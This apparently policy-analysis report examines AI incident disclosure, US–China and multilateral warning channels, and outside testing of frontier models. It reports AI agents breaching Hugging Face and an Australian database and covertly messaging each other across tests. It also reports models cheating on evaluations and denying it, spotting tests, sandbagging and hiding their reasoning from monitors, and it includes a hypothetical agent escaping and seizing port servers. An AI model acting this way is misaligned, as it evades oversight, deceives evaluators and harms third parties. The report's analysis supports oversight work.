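GovAI's proposed **safe harbour** would give companies some legal protection for early and candid reports. OpenAI disclosed the breach a day after connecting it to its agents, so protection could hardly have sped up that announcement. There was more room to shorten the delays over the wiki and the Australian database, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether fear of lawsuits caused them. Broad protection might also prevent victims in Hugging Face's position from claiming damages. IAPS has proposed a financial incentive, in which developers pay a deposit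 up front and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith.

Finally, GovAI recommends that developers **plan their fixes, that someone check them, and that the lessons reach the whole industry**. Events in the first week of July support this recommendation. OpenAI closed the weakness it had found, but leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' message board. An outside reviewer might have asked why agents in supposedly separate tests could still communicate. The agents set up a new message board on 8 July. A warning in early July would have let other developers start checking their own agents weeks before OpenAI's public disclosure.

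### Hugging Face's call for the full records

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called on OpenAI to release the agents' traces, the step-by-step records of what they did, and to provide $100 million in computing resources for cybersecurity, according to ThreatCluster's *Hugging Face Faces Security Breach from Rogue AI Agent* (2026). With the traces, outside researchers could check OpenAI's account and look for behaviour that its chosen investigators had missed. Security teams could also use them to train tools to recognise such an attack.

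The security objection to releasing logs is serious, and Hugging Face's conduct supports it. The logs contained working attack methods and credentials. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work. It then used an open-weight model on its own machines, and counted it as a benefit that none of this material left the company. Companies can replace stolen credentials before releasing a log, but the attack methods would remain in it.

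Privacy is another problem, because the agents read private datasets and used accounts that belonged to people who had no part in the test. OpenAI cannot waive those people's privacy. The trade-secret objection mainly protects OpenAI. Raw reasoning from an unreleased model could help competitors train their own models, and the records would reveal how OpenAI builds and tests its systems.

These arguments weigh more against publishing everything than against sharing it with qualified outsiders. METR and Redwood Research read unedited reasoning and reported that OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. But OpenAI chose the readers and set the limits, which was a weakness of the arrangement. A public authority could make those choices instead, and could give an affected company such as Hugging Face the records that concern its own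 systems.

### OpenAI's disclosure scheme

On 16 September, OpenAI introduced a voluntary scheme for disclosing misaligned behaviour. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out which examples the company will report, how it will handle them and what each report will include. The six reports released with it cover behaviour from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) also describes a new internal process for reporting safety issues.

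The scheme can cover behaviour that causes no measurable harm, such as the takeover of the wiki, for which the law sets no obvious deadline. OpenAI also promises in its technical report a protocol that specifies who must be told about a warning sign, depending on its severity, and who can stop a test or notify affected parties. With such a protocol in place on 27 June, the decision might not have been left to the on-call staff.

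OpenAI still decides what counts as misalignment, how serious it is and when to publish, and it can disclose only what it finds. After the breach, the company searched millions of records of its models' training and test runs, far more than the 1,300 transcripts that METR and Redwood Research received. No outsider could easily match that search, but its size does not solve the problem of a company investigating its own managers, especially while a state attorney general is investigating the company. Only an internal group of safety leaders and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board reviewed the work.

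In its August report, OpenAI admitted that some of the early signals could have triggered a faster response. It was still reviewing how it responds to misaligned behaviour during training and testing, and no rule requires it to publish the result.

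## How governments would warn each other

An OpenAI agent entered Australia's health statistics service in June 2026, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September, when OpenAI told it. Even if the company had reported the event to officials in Brussels or California in June, those officials would have had no settled procedure for passing the report to the Australian government.

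A warning from abroad can also help a country that has not been attacked, because its hospitals may run the same model or its developers may be training models with the same weakness.

National cybersecurity teams already exchange regular warnings about attacks and software flaws, and since 2024 the United Nations has kept a directory of officials whom other governments can contact about a cyber incident. These contacts would probably work for an AI agent that breaks into a foreign server, because the victim needs the same information as after any intrusion, such as which flaw the attacker used. They are less suited to a report that a model deceived its testers. Secrecy rules can also limit what governments share. For example, the EU's AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators only if it has a confidentiality arrangement with them.

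The Center on International Cooperation describes AI diplomacy in September 2026 as having three tracks: coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow US–China deal on incidents, and UN processes that are still new. The first two tracks have each led to a plan for sharing warnings, but the two plans are not connected.

### The US–China channel

US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the proposal left out American controls on chip exports and that Beijing had not yet said whether it would accept. China agreed within days, and both governments announced the system at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States, which ran from 23 to 25 September.

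The American and Chinese statements are short and nearly identical, except that the United States prefers the term "super intelligence" to "AI". Each announces a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and China "in November 2026". The channel takes up one sentence in China's list of eight results from the visit, published in CCTV News' *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026).

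According to EconoTimes, Bessent has since said he wants each government to be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models.

| Question | Public answer by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| When did the two sides agree? | During the state visit of 23–25 September 2026 |
| Is there a text? | Each government issued its own short statement; no joint text is public |
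| Which incidents should they notify? | "Serious" ones, according to Bessent; neither side has published a threshold |
| How fast? | Swiftly, according to Bessent; no number of hours |
| Who sends and receives alerts? | Not public |
| What should the recipient do? | Not public |
| Has either side used it? | Not known |

It is unclear whether the channel is operating. In his speech on 10 November, Bessent spoke only of an agreement to establish it. He expected Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue, including an exchange of best practices for testing models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the leaders met on 19 November, Bessent said one of the trip's main achievements was an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should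 involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report of his remarks, does not mention the incident channel. It is also not publicly known whether the two governments held the AI exchange due in November.

If governments send alerts only about their own countries' models, some dangerous events will go unreported. Suppose criminals in a third country attack an American hospital with an open-weight Chinese model. The model's developer has no logs of the attack, so the Chinese government may have nothing to report. American investigators would have information about the attack, and China might want it because the same criminals could attack a Chinese hospital next.

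It also matters which officials run the channel. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) cites China's commerce ministry as saying that the first AI dialogue took place within the two countries' trade consultations. If the channel also runs through trade officials, it will have regular meetings and senior attention, but a dispute over tariffs could interrupt it. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two militaries will separately sign a memorandum on crisis communication. An AI agent's attack on a power grid could concern both trade and military officials, and the governments have not said which would call first.

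On 28 September, a journalist asked China's foreign ministry whether the new mechanism reflected the narrower American approach to AI diplomacy. Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) reports only a general answer from the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, who said that China was willing to keep talking to Washington and wanted the UN to be the main forum.

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of provisional recommendations from outside experts, proposes a voluntary channel for technical information only. It would cover problems that threaten both countries, such as malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and misuse by non-state groups. The two governments would deal elsewhere with attacks that one attributes to the other. They would also exchange routine messages between emergencies to keep the channel in use.

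In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing dialogue that draws on the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' militaries meet to discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see a benefit.

The maritime talks have continued, but with interruptions. China cancelled them in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI channel could also fail when relations are bad, which is when a misunderstanding is most dangerous.

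### Singapore's proposed pilot

Singapore's proposal is open to more countries. On 28 October 2026, Norway and Finland hosted a virtual leaders' meeting that involved the European Commission and 22 countries, as a follow-up to September's Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested that interested countries start a pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents. As AsiaOne describes it, the work would go in this order:

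1. The participants agree on a common set of incident categories.
2. They agree on what information to share about each incident.
3. They explore how to collect and exchange the reports securely.
4. They test the arrangement, identify practical difficulties, and only then consider a wider framework.

Participation in the pilot would be voluntary, and the exchange of incident reports would respect legitimate security and commercial sensitivities, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). Wong wanted small groups of countries from different regions to lead particular pieces of work and build on existing efforts.

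The OECD's incident format is an obvious starting point for the first two steps, but the participants would have to require the names of the AI system and its developer, which the format makes optional. A government that receives a warning needs both names to find out whether its own ministries use the same model.

The third step, sharing reports between countries, is harder. A single database would let participants spot patterns across countries, but it would also attract spies and criminals. If each country instead sent its reports only to those it trusted, a leak would do less damage, but fewer people would see any pattern. Wong did not choose between such designs.

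Wong also wanted to hear from users of AI, so reports under the pilot could come from a hospital, bank or ministry. This suits Singapore and other countries that host few or no frontier developers, because they can collect these reports without asking foreign companies for information. But users usually see only what a model did on their own systems. A hospital can report that an agent deleted patient records, but it usually wouldn't know that the agent had ignored instructions in an earlier test.

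The meeting produced no agreement on the pilot. Finland and Norway announced in a joint statement that experts from interested countries would continue to discuss ways to improve AI safety. They set no timetable and did not announce that anyone had accepted Wong's proposal or that it would go ahead.

### Early warning in the Paris Declaration

Finland and Norway signed the Paris Declaration 12 days after their own meeting. Singapore is not among the signatories on the Dutch list.

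In the Government of the Netherlands' copy, policymakers, researchers and developers are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". The signatories call rapid alert systems essential for preventing one failure from setting off others. They want to base these systems on existing arrangements for responding to incidents, including those for cybersecurity. This is sensible because the cybersecurity teams already know one another.

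The wording is weaker on what the signatories might do together. They saw value in aligning how they classify incidents and in exploring a possible "cooperation mechanism". They named no contact points, no operator and no deadline for deciding whether to set up the mechanism.

The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the American or Chinese government. An American company could therefore warn the British or Japanese government directly instead of going through its own government. This would probably be faster, but the company would decide whether to send the warning and what to put in it. No Chinese developer signed, so this route covers only part of the industry.

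### What nuclear, health and aviation rules can offer

Governments have warned each other about other dangers for decades, under rules that set out who must tell whom. Three of these systems are the most useful comparisons.

| | Nuclear accidents | Disease outbreaks | Air accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (1986) | International Health Regulations (2005) | Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, under the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) |
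| Trigger | A release of radioactive material, actual or likely, that may cross a border and affect another state's safety | An event that may become an international public health emergency | An accident or serious incident involving an aircraft |
| Deadline | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after the national authority has assessed the event | Minimum of delay; preliminary report within 30 days; final report within 12 months if possible |
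| Recipient | States that may be affected, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | World Health Organization (WHO) | States where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built; ICAO for larger aircraft |
| Record | Contact points in place worldwide, but no state admitted a release in 2017 | Fast reports in some outbreaks, slow replies in others, and penalties for countries that report | Usually prompt notice; many final reports late or missing |

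The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet government made no public announcement until 28 April, after a nuclear plant in Sweden had detected the radiation. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that September. Under the convention, a state must report the time, place and nature of an accident, and then information that helps others limit the harm, such as the likely cause and the weather. Each party must also name a contact point that is available at all hours.

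The contact points could work for AI with almost no changes. They cost little, and governments could name them before agreeing on the definition of an incident.

The convention works partly because other countries can detect radiation from an accident. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied responsibility and no state sent a notification. Other countries still knew that a release had occurred and could check that it posed little danger to their people. Software failures often leave no such trace abroad. If someone steals a model's weights in one country, no instrument in another will register the theft. Even the victim of an incident may not know its source, as Hugging Face found in July 2026. A government that hides an AI incident is therefore less likely to be found out than one that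 hides a nuclear accident.

Health officials have to decide whether to report a disease outbreak before they understand it. The International Health Regulations give them four questions to answer: Is the effect on public health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Could it well spread internationally? Could it well lead to restrictions on travel or trade? If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify the WHO. Countries must always report a few diseases, such as smallpox.

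A similar set of questions could work for AI. Officials might ask whether the model acted against instructions, whether it reached systems outside its developer's control, whether copies of the model are running elsewhere, and whether the cause is still unknown. They could answer most of these on the first day, without estimating how much harm might have followed.

The regulations also let the WHO act on unofficial reports. On 31 December 2019, its staff found a public notice about pneumonia cases in Wuhan. The WHO asked China for information the next day and got a reply on 3 January, although the rules call for an initial reply within 24 hours. A deadline alone therefore does not ensure a prompt reply. But the WHO could ask without waiting for a formal notification, and a similar right would help a government that heard about an AI incident from a victim or a journalist.

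Countries may also suffer for reporting honestly. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, and within days many countries had banned travellers from southern Africa. If a government reports a fault in a domestic company's model, foreign customers could likewise drop the product.

In disease control, laboratories in many countries can study a virus once they have a sample or its genetic sequence. This is hard to replicate for an unreleased AI model, which only the developer and anyone it gives access can examine.

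Wong took aviation as his model. Under Annex 13, the country where an aircraft crashes notifies the other countries concerned and leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built can each send a representative to take part. Investigations are meant to prevent accidents, and the rules keep them separate from questions of blame.

This division of roles would be valuable for AI. If the same rule had applied to the Medicare breach, Australia would have led the inquiry. The United States, as the developer's home country, would have had the right to take part and a duty to provide relevant information, so Australia would not have had to rely on OpenAI's goodwill.

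An air crash happens in one place and leaves wreckage, but an AI agent might run in an American data centre, pass through rented servers in Germany and damage a database in Brazil. All three countries could then claim that the accident happened there. A final report issued 12 months later would often come after the developer had replaced the model.

Sharing findings also does not guarantee that anyone will act on them in time. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, American investigators took part in the inquiry, and the preliminary report came out within about a month. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia the following March, and both crashes involved the same automatic flight control system.

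### An invented incident at three ports

Suppose that in May 2027 an AI agent escapes from an internal test at an American company. Looking for more computing power, it finds a previously unknown flaw in cargo-handling software and takes over servers at port terminals in Shanghai, Singapore and Mombasa. The cranes in Shanghai stop for three hours, but nobody is hurt. The port of Rotterdam uses the same software, but the agent has not reached it.

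Suppose also that Singapore and the Netherlands have joined the pilot, and that the United States, China and Kenya have not.

| Country | Under the current arrangements | With the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Learns of the escape when the developer notices and reports it | No change |
| China | Sees an attack that seems to come from American addresses; may get an alert from Washington | No change |
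| Singapore | The terminal operator tells the national cybersecurity agency, which may warn its usual contacts | The agency also files a report in the agreed format |
| Netherlands | May hear through cybersecurity contacts or the press | Receives Singapore's report and can check Rotterdam's terminals |
| Kenya | May hear through cybersecurity contacts or the press | No change, unless the participants warn countries outside the group |

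Officials in Beijing would first want to know whether the American government had attacked the port. In a prompt call, American officials could tell them that the agent came from a company's test and that the company was shutting it down. But they could make that call only after the developer had recognised the agent as its own. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face's main systems. With a similar delay here, China would hear nothing through the channel while it was deciding how to respond. Even with a prompt call, Beijing would have only the word of an American official, who would be relying on the company's.

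The pilot would do more for Rotterdam. Singapore could describe the flaw and how the attacker behaved, and the Dutch authorities could use that to disconnect the vulnerable servers. The report would not identify the agent's developer, because Singapore would not know who it was. Once the American company came forward, Singapore could update its report, but the pilot would not require the company to supply its logs.

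### Obstacles and proposed remedies

#### Revealing weaknesses that others could exploit

Singapore's warning about the cargo software would also show how to break into a port. The more governments receive it, the more likely it is that someone will leak it or an intelligence agency will use it. One remedy is to send the warning in stages. The first notice would name the affected product and the urgent step to take, and the technical details would follow once the manufacturer had fixed the flaw. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, suggests that the United States and China begin by sharing limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

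Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) recommends that governments separate mandatory reporting of critical incidents, joint work to contain them, and protected sharing of near misses and vulnerabilities. This would let a government share the most dangerous details only with the people repairing the damage. But a warning with too little detail may be useless. If the first notice to Rotterdam had contained only a warning to watch for unusual activity, its staff would not have known what to disconnect.

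#### Exposing a national champion

Governments have commercial and strategic reasons to protect their leading AI companies. Bessent argued in November that keeping American laboratories' technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, AsiaOne reports. An American official who shares that view will hesitate to send Beijing evidence that an American model is out of control, and Chinese officials will hesitate for similar reasons.

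Leaving the company's name out of the first alert would make governments slightly more willing to warn each other, although the recipient could often guess the name. Reports from victims and users would help more. A government that expects Singapore to report the port attack anyway can do much less to protect its company by staying silent, and may avoid some embarrassment by warning others early. Such reports only help with incidents that people abroad can see. If a model deceived its testers but affected nothing outside the company, only the developer and those it chose to tell would know.

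#### False alarms and misread events

Alerts can do harm if officials misinterpret them. According to a text from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, governments that already distrust each other could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for intentional escalation. EconoTimes reports that Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the United States and China lack both shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond. If governments send too many minor alerts, the recipients might also stop reading them carefully.

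Routine messages would give officials some practice in telling an ordinary fault from a crisis. Microsoft also proposes joint cross-border exercises, which could show, for example, that participants understand "loss of control" differently. Governments could state how confident they are in each alert, so that they could send early warnings and correct them later without embarrassment.

The channel would not expose a deliberate lie. A government that had attacked a foreign port could use it to describe the attack as a malfunction. To avoid this problem, the provisional recommendations for a US–China channel exclude attacks that one side attributes to the other's government. But in the first hours the victim often doesn't know who is responsible, so officials would have to use the channel before they knew whether the exclusion applied.

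#### Countries that cannot test models

Many governments have no AI security institute and no frontier developer, so they have little information to offer and others have little reason to include them. They may also be unable to check whether a warning applies to the systems they use. The provisional recommendations keep the US–China channel bilateral because coordination is easier with fewer parties. As a result, a country like Kenya in the port example, which suffered the same attack as China, would not be notified.

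Some remedies require few resources. Microsoft proposes that each country designate a national point of contact and that governments use common fields for incident information. Common fields would reduce paperwork for Microsoft, which sells AI worldwide, but they would also help small governments. If the fields included immediate protective steps, an ordinary cybersecurity team could act on a warning without testing the model. Countries with an institute could also run tests for neighbours that lack one.

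The nuclear convention goes further by requiring a state that has an accident to notify every state that may be physically affected, including those with no reactors and nothing to offer in return. Neither Wong's proposal nor the Paris Declaration contains such a duty for AI.

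## Testing of models by outsiders

A government that receives a warning about a foreign model can judge the danger better if someone other than the developer has already tested the model. Independent evaluation also helps the public check what developers publish about their own models. OpenAI, Anthropic and several other developers let outsiders test their models, but the developer usually decides who the testers are, what they see and how long they have.

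### What an outside test adds

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum has set out three purposes for testing by outsiders. They can confirm that a developer's own tests were sound, check its safety claims by other methods, and supply skills or staff that the developer lacks.

Outside testers can also disagree with the developer. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, including the risk that they could automate AI research. METR, the research organisation that helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, read a private version along with extensive unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible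 that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. People who read only the public report lacked the data to make that judgement.

### One test, from agreement to publication

In September 2026, under an unpaid agreement with Anthropic, METR evaluated the company's model Claude Mythos 5.2 to find out how far it could speed up AI research. Anthropic gave METR access through an API, an interface that lets outside software send a model instructions and receive its answers. Anthropic also filled in a questionnaire and made a researcher available for an interview.

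The most informative task was a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. By 23 September, METR (2026) had concluded that Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than an earlier Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, at tasks whose results can be checked. METR was uncertain, but thought Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research.

METR then drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit. METR approved the final text, which appeared in Anthropic's system card for the model. METR posted the text on its website on 9 November, almost seven weeks after reaching its conclusions.

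Anthropic still decided whether to release the model. METR could have refused to endorse the edited summary, which would have embarrassed the company but not stopped the launch. Only a government with the legal power to block the release could have stopped it. The EU AI Office, for example, can restrict a model that breaks the AI Act.

This test also depended on Anthropic for much of its evidence, as did METR's previous test of a Mythos model, version 5.1. For that earlier test, Anthropic supplied its own scores on 212 benchmarks. METR (2026) had API access to the model for ten business days and used its own tests mainly to complement the information Anthropic provided.

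### Levels of access and what they can establish

Security specialists distinguish black-box access, in which testers see only a model's answers, from white-box access, which includes its weights, training data and development records. Grey-box access lies in between. Developers grant different combinations of access, and what testers can conclude depends on the combination.

| Access | What testers can do | What they may be able to establish | What remains uncertain |
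|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Use the model as a customer would | That the released product can do something dangerous | Whether the model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because a safeguard intervened |
| Version without safeguards | Give it tasks that the public version would refuse | What a criminal could do after bypassing the safeguards or stealing the weights | How well the safeguards work, unless testers also have the public version |
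| Unedited reasoning | Read the text a model writes while working | Whether it planned to cheat or suspected a test | Any reasoning that the model did not write down |
| Internal records | Read logs and staff surveys, and interview employees | How the company uses the model and whether it follows its safety framework | Anything that the company did not record or share |
| Training information and weights | Search the training data, study the model's internal workings or train it further | Whether it had seen the test answers, or has abilities that ordinary prompts miss | Its aims, which researchers cannot yet reliably read from its weights |

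A single success shows that a model can do a task, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt, more time or better tools. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities without more hard tasks. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but based this judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

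A test's budget matters for the same reason. A model may find a software flaw only after many attempts, each of which uses computing power. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has warned that low-budget tests may understate what models can do in cyberattacks, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

Deeper access can help outside testers discover that a high score is misleading. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received a version without the usual safeguards and another that showed its raw reasoning. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's abilities therefore depended heavily on how METR detected and counted cheating.

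Outsiders can learn things from a developer's internal records that they cannot learn by testing its models. Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It examined data on computing power, staffing and the performance of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

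The public can't check most of the reasoning behind that estimate. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe which important evidence was missing.

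### From voluntary tests to the Paris wording

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, some governments and leading AI companies agreed that governments should have a role in testing new models before and after release. Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI) says it had begun such tests by February 2024. The companies took part voluntarily.

Later texts have alternated between firmer and looser wording:

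| Text | What it asks for | Who decides whether a test takes place |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Companies should consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate" | The company |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Independent outside evaluation, with two exceptions | The company at first, but the AI Office can question its decision |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation" | Nobody yet, since the text is an appeal |
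| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Developers support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | The company, unless national law requires a test |

The EU Code has the most detailed conditions. A signatory can do without outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe to one that has already gone through a full assessment, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the added uncertainty when it assesses the risk. This second exception is realistic, because few people can test whether a model would help someone with biological weapons, but it could also encourage signatories to search half-heartedly.

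The Call for Control (text published by the President of the Republic of Finland) says evaluators should have "sufficient access to assess risks". The Paris text (Government of the Netherlands' copy) has no such standard. Developers promise to support outside evaluation only in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already gives METR ten days of API access could reasonably conclude that it need not change anything.

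The Paris Declaration is firmer in another passage, where the signatories' commitment to meet national safety standards includes "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". However, the effect of this commitment depends on national rules.

The governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway joined both texts within seven weeks, so the softer language in Paris does not necessarily mean that they changed their minds. Only political leaders backed the Call, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed the Paris text, and companies are less likely to sign a text that makes testing mandatory.

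In December, Microsoft called for governments to require testing of the most advanced models before release, which goes further than the text it had signed in Paris. A legal requirement would also bind its competitors, including those that did not sign.

### The international network of AI institutes

Government testers have had their own international group since November 2024, originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members agreed to change its name and mandate at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, and it is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The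 United Kingdom coordinates its work in 2026.

The members have run three joint exercises, mainly to find out why testers get different results:

| Exercise | What the members did | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on two software platforms | Differences in method could change the results, so testers need to record their settings |
| February 2025 | Checked safeguards in ten languages and compared AI graders with human ones | Safeguards and AI graders were not equally reliable in every language |
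| July 2025 | Tested AI agents for data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity risks | Agents raise extra problems of method, because testers must judge the steps as well as the final answer |

Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes documented their methods and debugged code together for the first exercise, according to a report by the network. This coordination affects whether one country can rely on another's test. If a British and a Japanese institute score the same model differently, officials need to know whether the model behaved differently or the testers used different settings.

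The second exercise matters most to countries whose languages developers test less. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Government, 2025) lists Kenya among the other participants. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language, so a developer's English-language results could falsely reassure Kenyan officials. The United States is not on the published participant lists for either 2025 exercise.

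In July 2026, the network completed its first best-practice guide for outside evaluators. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the guide covers setting clear objectives, making results comparable, bringing out a model's full abilities, and running and recording tests. Canada's institute separately proposed that evaluators publish their aims and methods but withhold sensitive material, such as test data on weapons or details of how to bypass safeguards. This proposal could help the Paris signatories decide which findings belong in their planned public repository.

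The network has no authority over developers, so it cannot demand access to a model, require answers or delay a launch. Its members have only the powers their own laws give them, which vary widely. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model, while Britain's AISI depends on agreements with companies. China is not a member, so the network has no partner in the country with the most important developers outside the United States.

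Countries outside the network can still draw on some of its expertise. On 12 November, Britain and Norway announced plans to exchange best practices on testing, as well as knowledge of advanced models' capabilities and risks. Their statement, the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), creates no legal obligations.

### Thirty days for the US government

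President Trump's Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, asks developers to give the US government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, according to a legal note on Mondaq. Those partners may get a model with strong hacking abilities long before the public does. An earlier draft reportedly set the limit at 90 days, but the White House pulled it on 21 May after Trump raised concerns about competition with China, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026).

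The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the order left "covered frontier models" undefined and told officials to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The order also stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing.

Two events that month made participation look less voluntary. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. Anthropic withdrew both models from public use until 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. It objected to making this a lasting arrangement, according to the risk consultancy RANE (2026).

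Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, makes the same argument in more detail. No law required developers to grant early access, but after the government had forced one leading model off the market, a developer that refused could expect similar treatment.

The argument is persuasive about the pressure on developers, but the system lacks many normal features of a licence, such as published criteria, a formal decision and a right of appeal. The administration also disputes the description. In July, CNBC reported that the White House was choosing which organisations could use the newest models, but an official told the broadcaster that the White House did not approve companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

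The secrecy makes it hard to judge who is right. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised the framework, but did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or the start date. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that Protect Democracy, a legal advocacy group, is suing for information about the framework. Other governments therefore can't tell from the public record whether an American model passed a demanding test, passed a superficial one or wasn't tested at all.

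The US government can also affect whether other countries test American models. In April 2026, Britain's AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. It wanted to make sure US systems were secure first, according to a Reuters report published by Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

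*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the US administration reversed its request within weeks. Britain still briefly faced losing early access to models, even though it has one of the world's best-funded AI testing institutes and close ties with Washington. A smaller country would have less influence over such a decision.

### Models that are harder to monitor

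On 2 December 2026, AISI published evidence that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. It defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Broadly, newer models can do more difficult work without writing out their reasoning, and can better control what their written reasoning reveals.

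Some models can already distinguish many tests from real use. An evaluator who reads a model's reasoning can sometimes see that it has detected a possible test or is deliberately underperforming. If the model can do either without leaving a written trace, the evaluator may mistake good behaviour during the test for good behaviour in general.

*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI had earlier found that all five frontier models in one set of cybersecurity tests cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. Manual review can still catch much of this cheating, but people cannot read every record from thousands of long test runs. If they use another model to help, they also have to check that model's work.

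Testing is useful despite these problems. If testers see a model do something dangerous, they have evidence that does not depend on its written reasoning. A test in which nothing goes wrong is weaker evidence, but it is the kind that companies most need before a launch.

### Can outsiders test well enough?

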